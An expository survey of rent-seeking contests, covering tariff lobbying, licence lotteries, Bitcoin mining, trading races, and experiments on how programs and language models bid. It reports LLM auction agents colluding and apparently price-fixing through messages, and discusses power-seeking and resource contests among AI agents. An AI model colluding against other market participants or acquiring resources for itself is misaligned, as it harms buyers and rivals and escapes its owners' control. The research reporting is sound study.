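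In the 2016 election cycle, these firms spent an average of $5 on lobbying and $2.50 on campaign contributions for every $1 million of assets, or $75,000 for a firm with $10 billion. The figures show roughly how small ordinary political budgets are compared with the value of one exemption, though they predate the tariffs and so don't include what firms spent to win exemptions. Fotak and colleagues also mention Meco, a Tennessee grill manufacturer that spent $40,000 lobbying the trade office and won several exemptions.

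Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, examined all 52,745 tariff exclusion requests and found that only 9% were backed by lobbying. After adjusting for industry and other differences, these requests were 5 percentage points more likely to be approved, compared with an average approval rate of 13%. For a listed firm with $51 million at stake, that increase is worth about $2.5 million. Still, 89 of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied won nothing.

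Some of this lobbying may have been useful. In Yan's model, firms know better than officials how much harm a tariff does, and lobbying is a costly way to inform officials. Yan calculates that lobbying reduced the total loss from the tariffs by about 18%, partly by directing exemptions to the products where they helped most. The waste would then be smaller than the amount spent on lobbying.

### Lotteries for licences

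Losses have been much larger where rivals can buy a chance of winning under a known rule. In the 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses users of the American airwaves, gave away licences for local mobile telephone networks. It awarded the licences in the first 30 markets after comparing the applicants at hearings, then assigned the other 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Each citizen could enter once per market but had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a network.

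Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes how "application mills" prepared the engineering plans and financial papers for thousands of supposed telephone companies. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 284 for each licence. Citing his 1993 study with Robert Michaels, Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, an average of $1,250–2,500 per application.

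He adds that the Treasury lost several times as much by not selling the licences. If "several" means three to five, and a sale would have raised the licences' full value, the applicants used up between a fifth and a third of that value. This rough figure is hundreds of times the sugar industry's share. The effort did not help find good operators, because owners later traded the licences in an active market.

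In theory, free entry should have raised the loss to the full value of the licences, but on these figures an application was worth three to five times what it cost. Some people probably stayed out because they were cautious, and others may not have heard of the lottery in time.

The American government also ran a lottery for oil leases. According to the Cato Institute, by 1980 middlemen had built up "stables" of blank application forms that people had signed in return for a drink or a small payment. An oil company could order fifty applications for a single parcel. The scheme used up the middlemen's time, whereas the drinks and payments were transfers to the people who signed.

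In 1994 the FCC began auctioning licences, and by April 1996 winning bids totalled more than $20 billion. Some winners later failed to pay, but the rest of the money went to the Treasury rather than being spent on wasted applications.

### Why political spending might be so low

The visible money understates the cost, which explains part of the puzzle. PACs spent $579 million in 2000, but only $281 million went to candidates or on campaigning for them. The rest, about another dollar for each dollar of support, paid for overheads and other political work. Managers' time is a further cost. These costs could double or triple the measured shares, and including lobbying could multiply them by twenty, but the sugar industry's share would still be below 0.1%.

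The prize may also be smaller than it looks. Hillman and Long recount Tullock's argument that democratic governments have to hide their favours, and so grant them in wasteful forms. His example was a city that keeps nearly empty buses running to benefit the drivers. If a route costs the public 100 and leaves its drivers only 20 better off than in their next best job, they have no reason to spend more than 20 on defending it. Most of the loss then comes from running the buses, and a measure of lobbying costs would not include it.

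Tullock's other reason was that groups usually seek favours that all their members share, which tempts each member to leave the spending to the rest. This can greatly reduce total spending. Suppose two industries of 100 equal firms compete in a plain lottery for a policy worth 100 to the winning industry, or 1 to each of its firms. If each industry acted as a single player, it would spend 25, for a combined 50. But a firm that decides for itself counts only its own gain of 1, so each industry spends just 0.25 in total, and the dissipation rate falls from 50% to 0.5%.

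Free riding explains the sugar and dairy producers' low spending well. It may also have held down lobbying over the tariffs, because an exemption covered every importer of the same product. It is a poor explanation for low spending by a defence firm that wants a contract for itself.

Spending may be low because few rivals take part. Only 60% of the 500 largest American companies had a PAC in 2000, and about a third of industries had none. In some models, a few donors get large returns on small contributions because many politicians compete for their money. Ansolabehere and colleagues find this unrealistic, because such returns should attract more donors. Yan argues that few firms lobbied for the tariff exemptions because lobbying has a high fixed cost. But Yan infers that cost partly from how few firms lobbied, so it is not independent evidence for the explanation.

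High returns are also weaker evidence of a missed opportunity than they seem. Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the sugar industry's contributions, the House of Representatives would have voted 210 to 203 to end the sugar subsidy. With them, it voted 267 to 146 to keep it. The industry's average return was enormous, but it already had more votes than it needed, so spending another $3,000 to win one more would not have helped.

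Most studies find that money has much less influence than Stratmann found. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 of them and found that in three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes in Congress or appeared to work against the donor. In their own analysis of votes on business issues from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with his or her own record in other years.

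If that is right, contest theory predicts low spending. Two equal rivals together spend a fraction r/2 of the prize, so spending of 0.1% corresponds to an r of 0.002. At that value, a rival that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.03%.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part, much as they give to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in campaign money in 2000, at an average of $115 each. Top executives gave about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. In elections for state governor, campaign spending rose in step with personal income, while the size of the state's budget made no difference. Most of this money was therefore not given to win favours, so we can learn little about contests by comparing it with the federal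 budget.

Influence seems to be stronger where a single office decides. Fotak and colleagues found that the Republican administration was 3.9 percentage points more likely to grant an exemption to a firm whose contributions to Republicans were one standard deviation higher. An equivalent increase in contributions to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.4 points. Contributions made no difference to exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year, which another department handled under an inspector general's oversight. Firms choose how much to give, so these differences may have other causes, but the contrast suggests that oversight can weaken the link between spending and winning.

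Fotak and colleagues suggest that firms also hold back because politicians punish those that backed their opponents. Before an election that either party could win, a firm does not know which contributions will help it. If the two parties reward and punish as much as each other, backing one of them in an even race gains 3.9 points half the time and loses 3.4 points half the time, for an average gain of under 0.3 points.

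These firms gave their money at least two years before the tariffs, which hardly anyone foresaw. Where firms and politicians deal with each other repeatedly, a contribution may buy general goodwill, and there is no clear way to divide its cost among the favours that follow. Repetition also affects the size of the prize, because some benefits have to be won again each year. American dairy producers, for example, have had to get their subsidy renewed every year since 1996. Suppose a subsidy like this pays 100 a year and two rivals together spend 50 on it every year. Someone who assumed it was permanent would value it at 2,000, at an interest rate of 5%, and conclude that the rivals spent 2.5% of the prize instead of 50%.

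### A prize whose value grows more slowly than its size

All these explanations are about politics, and none accounts for overspending in laboratories. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, try to explain both the low spending in politics and the overspending in laboratories with one assumption. They suppose that contestants value each further dollar of the prize less than the one before, while the burden of each further dollar of effort stays the same.

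Write Z for the prize in money and v(Z) for what it is worth to a contestant, measured in units of effort. In a plain lottery, v(Z) simply replaces the prize in Tullock's formula:

spending per rival = (n − 1) × v(Z) / n²

dissipation rate in money = [(n − 1)/n] × [v(Z)/Z]

For a small prize, v(Z) can be larger than Z, and the dissipation rate can then exceed 100% even though every contestant is choosing sensibly. As the prize grows, v(Z) falls below Z and the gap widens. The table gives the results for two rivals when v(Z) = √(10Z), so a $10 prize is worth exactly $10 of effort.

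| Prize | Worth in effort | Total spending | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.16 | $1.58 | 158% |
| $10 | $10 | $5 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $100 | $50 | 5% |
| $1 million | $3,162 | $1,581 | 0.16% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.005% |

Sharing the prize in proportion to spending can lower or raise the amount rivals spend, depending on how many there are. For a $1,000 prize, two rivals spend 3.5% of it when they share and 5% when one takes everything. Ten rivals spend 14% when they share and 9% when one takes everything, because sharing leaves each competing for a small amount, and small amounts matter most to them.

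The model fits the broad pattern of heavy spending on prizes of a few dollars and light spending on prizes worth billions, but it fits the details less well. For a fixed prize, v(Z)/Z is constant, so spending should exceed the standard prediction by the same percentage however many rivals there are. In the experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, though, the excess grew steeply with the number of rivals. The model also implies overspending when the highest spender wins, but the Amsterdam students did not overspend under that rule.

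The telephone lotteries also fit the valuation in the table poorly. The average licence was worth somewhere between $1 million and $3.5 million. For a prize of that size, the valuation predicts that rivals will spend less than 0.5% of its value, but the rate in the lotteries was 20–33%. A gentler curve that gave 25% for a $2 million licence would give about 5% for a $5 billion subsidy, which is over a hundred times the sugar industry's estimated share, even with lobbying included.

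The assumption is also more natural for people than for companies. Dickson and colleagues justify it by comparing contestants with workers, who value extra income less as they earn more, and by pointing to managers who want prestige as well as profit. But a company that hands its profits to shareholders has little reason to value its second million less than its first. Dickson and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual dissipation rate is a poor measure when the prize's value to contestants differs from its monetary value. The two rivals in the table always use up exactly half of what the prize is worth to them.

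### What researchers can observe

To calculate a dissipation rate, researchers need the value of the prize, the spending on it and the number of rivals who spent, but they seldom have all three. Hillman and Long note that winners usually credit their success to effort and competence and deny that they sought a favour.

Spending figures rarely cover only one prize. AllSides reported in an article on tariff lobbying that Apple's lobbying spending rose from $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.5 million in the first quarter of 2025, but Apple's filings also covered other matters, such as a bill on app stores. Spending by the pulp and paper company Paper Excellence rose from $80,000 to $270,000, and its filings covered several tariff questions. Calculating a dissipation rate from these sums would also require knowing what lower tariffs were worth to each company.

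Leaving out the losers' spending distorts the estimate even more. In a plain lottery with ten equal rivals, a researcher who finds only the winner's records will measure spending at 9% of the prize when the true figure is 90%. The FCC's lotteries avoided this problem because every loser had to file an application, which the FCC could count.

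## 2015 to 2026: Trading programs, blockchain bots and language models as rivals

When computers compete for money under written rules, it is often clear how spending affects the chance of winning. Bitcoin mining is close to a simple lottery that anyone can enter. Miners run machines that guess answers to a puzzle, and the first to guess right adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and collects a reward. Since April 2024 the reward has been 3.125 bitcoins plus fees. Every guess has the same tiny chance of being right, so a miner that makes 1% of the world's guesses wins 1% of the blocks on average. Adding machines doesn't produce more bitcoins overall, because the software makes the puzzle harder until a block again takes about ten minutes.

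A hundred equal miners would together spend 99% of the rewards, but differences in electricity prices lower this share. Suppose the rewards are worth 100 a day and a machine costs most miners 1 a day to run. Small miners join until 100 machines are running, because each machine then earns 1 a day on average. If 50 of the machines run on cheap power from a dam and cost only 0.7 a day, and no more cheap power is available, the total cost is 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 1 = 85, or 85% of the rewards.

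In its 2025 survey of miners, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Bitcoin used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and that miners paid a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity cost about $6.2 billion a year. Block rewards came to about 164,000 bitcoins a year, worth $10.7 billion at $65,000 each, roughly the price in mid-2024. Miners therefore spent about 58% of the prize on electricity alone. Including other running costs, which raised the median to $55.50 per megawatt-hour, they spent about 72%. These percentages exclude the cost of the machines, which lose most of their value within a few years.

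These percentages change with the price of bitcoin. At $100,000, the same electricity bill would be only 38% of the rewards until miners added more machines. When the price falls, miners who have already paid for their machines keep running them as long as the rewards cover the electricity, so total costs can exceed the rewards for a while.

Miners can't recover most of what they spend, but the spending does provide some security, because anyone who wanted to rewrite the record would need more computing power than all the other miners combined.

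### Races between trading programs

Stock exchanges usually handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When the price of an American share-index future moves in Chicago, the New York price of a fund that tracks the same index is out of date for a few thousandths of a second. The first program to reach New York trades at the old price. The race is an all-pay auction in which firms bid by spending on speed, because a program that arrives just behind the first gets nothing, although its owner has paid for much the same cables and engineers.

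Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated that the opportunities in this one pair of markets were worth about $75 million a year. One company spent about $300 million on a new cable that cut the round-trip time for data between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Firms became much faster but the prize did not shrink, so each new investment mostly cancelled out a rival's.

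In their model, firms keep entering until spending on speed equals the revenue it brings in, and ordinary investors bear the full cost through slightly worse prices. Posner made the same zero-profit assumption. The $75 million measures the size of the prize, not how much firms spent to win it.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used 43 days of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary trading records leave out, so they also showed who lost each race. For a large company's shares, there was about one race a minute, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading. The average race was worth about £2, but the total for the world's stock markets was around $5 billion a year.

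Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. If those six are about equally fast, they may well spend nearly the whole prize, since two equal rivals are enough to produce that result in an all-pay auction. If one or two have a lasting lead, the leaders keep part of the prize. The London data don't include what the firms spent on speed, so they can't show which case holds.

Some of that spending is a transfer, because exchanges keep as profit whatever they charge above cost for fast data and for space beside their computers. Spending on cables, radio towers and engineers' time, however, uses up resources. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then hold an auction, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would win nothing. Firms would then have to compete by offering better prices, and the money would go to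 other traders.

### Bots bidding for a place in line

On the blockchain Ethereum, a bot that spots a price difference between two exchanges needs its transaction to come before everyone else's. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian and colleagues, 2019) described bots that publicly outbid each other by raising the fees they offered to miners, who chose the order of transactions. A losing transaction usually still went into the block and failed, and the bot paid part of the fee. The contest was therefore partly an all-pay auction, much like a dollar auction at high speed.

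The fees were a transfer to miners, but they also gave miners a reason to run more machines, because Ethereum then used the same kind of mining as Bitcoin and higher fees made it more profitable. Bribes similarly make people compete for the official's job. In September 2022 Ethereum began choosing the people who add blocks, now called validators, according to the money they deposit. Since then much less of the fee income has been spent on electricity.

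*Open vs. Sealed* (2026) compares auction rules for this trade. It uses the all-pay auction to model cases where losing bots don't recover their computing costs or fees, and notes that this format is less common in practice than others. It also shows that a bot's bid in the all-pay auction equals its chance of winning multiplied by its bid in a sealed auction where only the winner pays.

A bot therefore spends the same on average under both rules, as revenue equivalence implies. But if only the winner pays, the validator receives the money, whereas computing effort spent on bidding is used up.

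Most of the bidding on Ethereum has moved to private channels where a losing bid costs nothing. On cheaper networks, the waste has come back in another form, because an attempt costs so little that a bot can send hundreds in the hope that one arrives at the right moment. Flashbots, a company that builds and studies these markets, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that on leading networks built on top of Ethereum, such bots took up more than half of the computing capacity but paid less than a tenth of the fees. Measuring the loss by fees alone would miss most of it, because it falls on other users of the crowded network.

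### People against trained agents

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people in Britain play a live version of the dollar auction online, against either another person or one of two programs. The prize was 100 points, bids rose in steps of 5, and only the player who was behind could end the round. Each of the 1,033 pairs played 30 rounds. One program imitated typical human play, and the other favoured the human choices that had turned out well. Both were small neural networks trained on about 104,000 human decisions, and neither was a language model.

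The closing price, which is the higher of the two final bids, averaged 50 over the 30 rounds for the median pair. It averaged more than the prize in 14.2% of pairs and at least twice the prize in 3.8%.

Since both players pay, total spending can exceed the closing price. If a round closes at 50, the loser has bid anything from 0 to 45, so the two have spent between 50 and 95. The loser is often several steps behind, because the typical player made more than half of their raises while already ahead. The dissipation rate for the median pair was therefore between 50% and 95%. Every pair whose closing price averaged above 100 spent more than the prize was worth, and a pair could have done so with an average as low as 53. The share of pairs that lost money together is thus between 14.2% and about half.

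The payment scheme makes heavy spending weaker evidence than it seems. People received a fixed £2.10 plus a penny for every 5 points, but they lost no money if they finished with a negative balance. Someone 400 points down with two rounds left could bid 200 for a prize of 100 without risking any money.

Facing either program lowered the median price by about 9 points. Pairs with a program started higher than human pairs, at about 75 in the first round compared with 47, but fell below them within three or four rounds. Yet both sides finished with a profit in only 5.1% of pairs with a program, compared with 14.9% of human pairs.

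Two people could do very well by taking turns. If they alternated wins at a bid of 5, each would end with 15 × 95 = 1,425 points, or £2.85. Some human pairs settled into a truce like this. The programs could hardly do so, because they never gave up when only one step behind. A person could therefore beat them only by raising again while in the lead. The programs had also learned from 206 human pairs, and both players had made a profit in only 28 of them. Ferraz and Houf say the result describes these two programs and might not hold for others.

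The program trained to do well earned an average of 171 points over the 30 rounds, while the imitator lost an average of 12. A few very good results raised both averages a lot. In the median pairing, the first program lost 85 points and the imitator lost 102.

Prices also depended on what people were told about their opponent, whoever they actually faced. The median price rose by 6.7 points when they heard that the opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 points when they heard that it might be an AI trained to play optimally. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no clear effect. A program's owner who wants rivals to spend less might therefore gain by advertising how well the program plays. However, each treatment ran as a separate session, so other differences between sessions may have contributed to these effects.

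### How much language models spend

Despite the many experiments on language models, there is little evidence on how they behave in all-pay contests. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in total. One of the games was an all-pay auction. Each model's competitiveness score combines that game with two ordinary auctions and a game about dividing troops between battlefields. The scores range from 0.28 to 0.38, so the models behaved alike.

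The combined score is a poor measure of dissipation. A sensible bidder offers the full value of the prize in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but only half of it on average in an all-pay auction between two equal rivals. A model could bid too much in one and too little in the other and still get an ordinary score.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for an all-pay auction. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 bid against each other, each with a private value drawn at random between $0 and $99. Of their bids, 94.67% were below the bidder's own value and 0.89% were above it.

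That sounds restrained, but in this auction bidding below one's value is very easy. The equilibrium bid is

b(v) = (2/3) × v³ / 99²

For a value of $66, the equilibrium bid is $19.60. A bidder who offered $40 would still be bidding below value, but would be spending twice the equilibrium amount. In equilibrium, the three bidders together spend $49.50 on average for a prize worth $74.25 to the winner, a dissipation rate of 67%. We can't tell how close the models came to that rate from the share of bids below value. Shah and colleagues also found that the bids varied a lot, and that some models bid very little even when they valued the prize highly.

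Other auctions in the same work suggest that reasoning before bidding reduces errors. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount in the private-value auctions where its bids could be compared with theory. Models without this extra reasoning made larger errors, often in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid more than the prize is worth to them, while most of the models that strayed bid less. Losers paid nothing in these auctions, so the results may not carry over to contests, where losers also pay. If reasoning models do as well in contests, the overspending that comes from human miscalculation should largely disappear.

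Teo (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* and found no published comparison of language models and people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Shah and colleagues come closest, loosely comparing their all-pay results with published findings on people. No full comparison seems to have appeared since Teo's review in May.

Teo expects models to play close to equilibrium in well-known games because their training data includes textbooks and papers that contain the solutions. On this view, a model should do well in a plain lottery described in the usual way but might do worse in an unfamiliar contest with the same incentives. Nobody has yet tested this with contests. The question matters for forecasting because an agent competing for a contract would rarely receive the problem in textbook form.

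### Programs that learn from results

Many bidding and pricing programs try something, see what it earns and adjust, rather than solving for an equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys when such programs settle at an equilibrium and when they cycle or behave chaotically.

Tullock contests are among the easier cases, because a small change in spending makes a small change in expected earnings. Suppose A and B compete in a plain lottery for 100, and each keeps adjusting its spending to raise its expected gain. If both spend 10, another unit of spending adds about 2.5 to expected winnings, so both spend more. If both spend 40, another unit adds only about 0.63, so both cut back. They stop adjusting when each spends 25, which is the equilibrium.

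In an all-pay auction, earnings jump as soon as one bid overtakes another, so methods for smooth games don't apply directly. Programs that chose the best reply to each other's last bid would raise their bids towards 100 a penny at a time, drop back and start again.

Learning can limit rivals' losses even if it never reaches a stable end point. Bichler and colleagues define a no-regret algorithm as one whose long-run average payoff is at least as high as that of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. Spending nothing is one action it could have repeated, so rivals that use no-regret algorithms can't lose money on average in the long run, and their total spending can't stay above the value of the prize. This holds for any number of rivals, though they may lose a lot while they are still learning.

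With two rivals who value the prize equally, one can say more. Add to each rival's score whatever the other spends:

score(A) = p(A) × V − x(A) + x(B)

score(B) = p(B) × V − x(B) + x(A)

Neither rival controls the amount added, so its best choices stay the same. But the two scores now always sum to V, so one rival can gain only what the other loses. By a standard theorem, the average behaviour of two no-regret learners in such a game approaches an equilibrium. In the long run they spend an average of 25 each in the plain lottery and 50 each in the all-pay auction, without overspending or learning to hold back together.

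Programs can hold back together only if they remember what their rivals did and respond to it. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs with such memory could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. Language models are usually given the whole history of play, so they can respond to it too.

### Do language models hold back together?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this with a rule almost identical to Tullock's. Copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for network capacity. Each agent received a share of the capacity equal to its share of total bids, and paid its bid whatever it received. The average payoff is the same as in a plain lottery, but the agents divided the prize instead of drawing for it. Dividing the prize also made people spend close to the equilibrium amount in laboratory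 experiments.

If the prize is rescaled to 100, two equal agents should bid 25 each. They did so when the prompt told them to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore later ones. With a different prompt and ten rounds to play, they bid much less. In one run, the first agent dropped to 5 and the second to 10, so the dissipation rate fell from 50% to 15%. The first agent earned 28 instead of 25, although its rival earned 57. The first agent wrote that it should stay at 5 and wait for the other to match it, which would give each of them 45.

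The agents' restraint owed much to that second prompt, which told them that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, each would keep its share and pay less. It also set low bids as the goal, suggested bidding well below the equilibrium as a signal, and advised them to punish a rival that took advantage. The result shows that the agents can carry out a plan to hold back together, but it is weak evidence that they would come up with the plan themselves.

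A third kind of prompt asked agents to maximise their total profit over many rounds without explaining how to cooperate. These agents changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. When agents weren't told how many rounds there would be, they switched unpredictably between short-term and long-term play, and the switching varied greatly from model to model.

Repeating this game gives the agents a reason to bid low. If both bid 5, one could do best by raising its bid to about 17, earning 60 that round instead of 45. If the other then went back to 25 for good, both would earn 25 a round, so the first agent would gain 15 once and lose 20 in every later round. Raising the bid is therefore worthwhile only in the last round. But if both agents can foresee that, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier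 round.

In practice, cooperation between the agents broke down only near the end of a related game studied by Yao and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much to produce. The agents cut their output together over the first five rounds. When the experimenters made one of them raise its output, the other retaliated, then stopped as soon as the first cut back. One agent began to produce more in the ninth of ten rounds, and in the tenth both acted purely in their own interest.

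Whether agents kept their bids low also depended on what they could see. Groups of more than two could do so when each agent saw every other agent's choices. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, although the total is all an agent needs to work out its own best bid. An agent that sees only the total can't tell which rival has raised its bid. Many real contests provide even less information, since a firm seldom knows the total its rivals have spent on lobbying.

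Being able to talk makes collusion easier, as it did for people in the laboratory. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions in which language models exchanged messages and OpenAI's o3 scored each game for signs of illegal collusion. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 75% for xAI's Grok 4 to 19% for the older Grok 3 Beta. Since o3 was also one of the bidders, some of the conduct it scored was its own. The scores measure how collusive the conversations looked and can't be converted into an amount of money saved.

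In Affonso's cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two played under different conditions, because the larger models faced only fixed strategies while the smaller ones also faced each other. But OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini, tested in the same way as GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 50.3% of the time. An owner who replaced one model with its successor could unintentionally turn a restrained bidder into an aggressive one.

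The models differed even more in the tenth and final round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. All of these models are several versions old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

Most of the cooperative models were also quick to retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent did not. If agents treat spending in a contest the same way, two such agents could keep their spending low for a long time, but a single rival that never limits its spending would soon bring both sides' spending to the equilibrium amount.

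## 1998 to 2026: Estimating what contested goals would cost an AI agent

An AI agent trying to prove theorems and one trying to design drugs would both do better with more computing power. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that computing power and other resources help with almost any goal, so sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default try to acquire them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found such arguments compelling but mostly philosophical, so they stated them mathematically and proved a version in what *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* calls a reasonable toy model. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, counts their result among several "power-seeking theorems" and disputes how much they establish.

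Even if Omohundro is right, this implies only that agents will want the same things. How much they spend on fighting depends on whether one agent can take those things from another. Two agents could each want every computer in the world and still spend almost nothing on conflict if locks, contracts and courts protect what each already has with few resources.

In a research project supervised by Alex Turner, Stavrianos tried to formalise competition for power among several agents. He defines an agent's power as the best result it could get given what the others do, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose A and B each lay down a coin, and A wins 100 if the coins match while B wins 100 if they differ. If both always lay heads, A wins, but B could have won by laying tails. Each could get 100 given what the other does, so their powers add up to 200. If both choose at random, neither can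 expect more than 50, so their powers add up to 100.

Turner proves that this holds whenever the players' rewards have a fixed total. Their powers add up to more than the total if anyone is playing badly, and to exactly the total in a Nash equilibrium. As agents get better at the game, they stop making mistakes that others can exploit. One reader objected that the result was fairly obvious, but Turner replied that his own first guess had been different. The fixed total is a bigger limitation for estimating waste, because whatever one player loses another gains, so nobody can use up any of the prize.

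### The estimate

Nobody has measured how much of an AI agent's resources rivals could capture, so the table shows the results of different assumptions and is not a forecast. It applies the budget-share formula from the conflict models to equal agents that cannot reach an agreement. In the last column, agents spend up to the ceiling, which equals the contested share.

| Contested share of resources | 2 agents, plain lottery | 10 agents, plain lottery | Full dissipation, 2 or 10 agents |
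|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

If each agent in the middle row starts with 1,000, then in the plain lottery with two agents, each spends 250 on attack and defence and uses the other 750 for its own goal. Half of that output, 375, is safe. The other half goes into a shared pool of 750, from which each agent wins 375 on average, so each ends up with 750. With ten agents, each spends 450 and ends up with 550. Under full dissipation, each spends 500 on average and ends up with 500, the same amount it would have kept without fighting.

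The contested share matters most. Raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies every figure by ten, whereas changing the contest rule or the number of rivals at most doubles the figures in any row. But all the columns assume that spending strongly affects who wins. If the contest is mostly luck, with a decisiveness of 0.1 instead of 1, two agents that contest half of everything spend only 3.2% of their resources instead of 25%. Low decisiveness is also one explanation for why industries spend so little on American politics.

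The figures rise in proportion to the contested share, so someone unsure of that share can use its average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that rivals could capture 5% of two agents' resources and a 10% chance that they could capture everything. The average contested share is then 14.5%, and the agents spend an average of 7.25% of their resources in a plain lottery. More than two thirds of that spending comes from the unlikely case where everything is contested.

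Small shares also add up if agents reinvest what they produce and have to defend it again every year. Two agents that each spend 5% of their resources on conflict every year will have about 40% less after ten years than if they had spent nothing on it.

### Unequal strength, private information and early agreements

Suppose two agents have 1,000 each and contest half of everything in a plain lottery, but A's spending counts for four times as much as B's, perhaps because A has better software. In the model, A then spends 174 and B spends 241, so the average share of resources spent on the contest is 21%, down from 25% when their spending counts equally. A wins 74% of the time and ends up with 1,002 on average, while B ends up with 583.

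Unequal strength reduces spending far more when the highest effective spender always wins. With a contested share of 10%, two equal agents spend 10% of their resources. If A's spending counts for four times as much, they spend roughly 2.5%, because B usually gives up and A can stay ahead by spending little.

Private information also lowers spending in that kind of contest. If no agent knows how much the others value the pool, the 10% in the last column could fall to roughly 5% with two agents or 9% with ten. But private information also makes the contest harder to avoid.

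An agreement reached before the agents arm could have the largest effect. Suppose two agents have an 80% chance of agreeing not to fight over half of their resources, and that inspections to enforce the agreement use 1% of each agent's resources. The expected share is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%, less than a quarter of the original figure.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. If the unequal pair do not yet know which of them will be stronger, each expects (1,002 + 583) / 2 = 793 from fighting, so both would gladly promise to leave each other's 1,000 alone. Once A knows it is stronger, it expects 1,002 from fighting and has no reason to accept that promise. B could still avoid a fight by handing over 100, which would leave A with 1,100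 and B with 900. A late agreement can therefore save just as much as an early one, but B has to give something up to get it, and the two may well fail to agree on how much.

### A race to settle space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists competing for stars that nobody owns yet. They send out "seeds", ships that each found a colony and later send out more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. He also assumes that colonies' goals vary enough, and the expansion lasts long enough, for the fastest colonies to take over the frontier.

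Suppose frontier colonies send out enough seeds for two from each colony to survive. Some descendants could then pull ahead of the rest by flying faster and accepting heavier losses. This continues until only one seed per colony survives on average, which is just enough to keep the frontier moving. Colonies at the frontier then have no surplus, much as free entry leaves firms with no profit.

Hanson finds that such colonists would invest heavily in protecting their seeds from hazards such as dust. If only one seed in a trillion gets through, doubling how far a seed can penetrate raises its chance to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

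Hanson's model predicts large regions behind the frontier that contain vast unused resources, so a race that consumes everything its leaders own could still consume only a small share of the resources they pass. Despite the paper's title, he does not estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists would burn.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what fast settlement would cost a civilisation that can turn matter into energy perfectly. Suppose a group has a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and uses the rest as fuel. Write c for the speed of light and γ for the ratio of a probe's total energy to its energy at rest. The fuel has to supply the probes' energy of motion, so

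(1 − f) × R × c² = (γ − 1) × f × R × c², which gives γ = 1/f

speed = c × √(1 − f²)

Burning half the mass gives 87% of the speed of light, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. On a journey of a billion light-years, the small gain in speed from burning 99% instead of 90% saves five million years. A close race could therefore use up nearly all of what a group has available for the launch.

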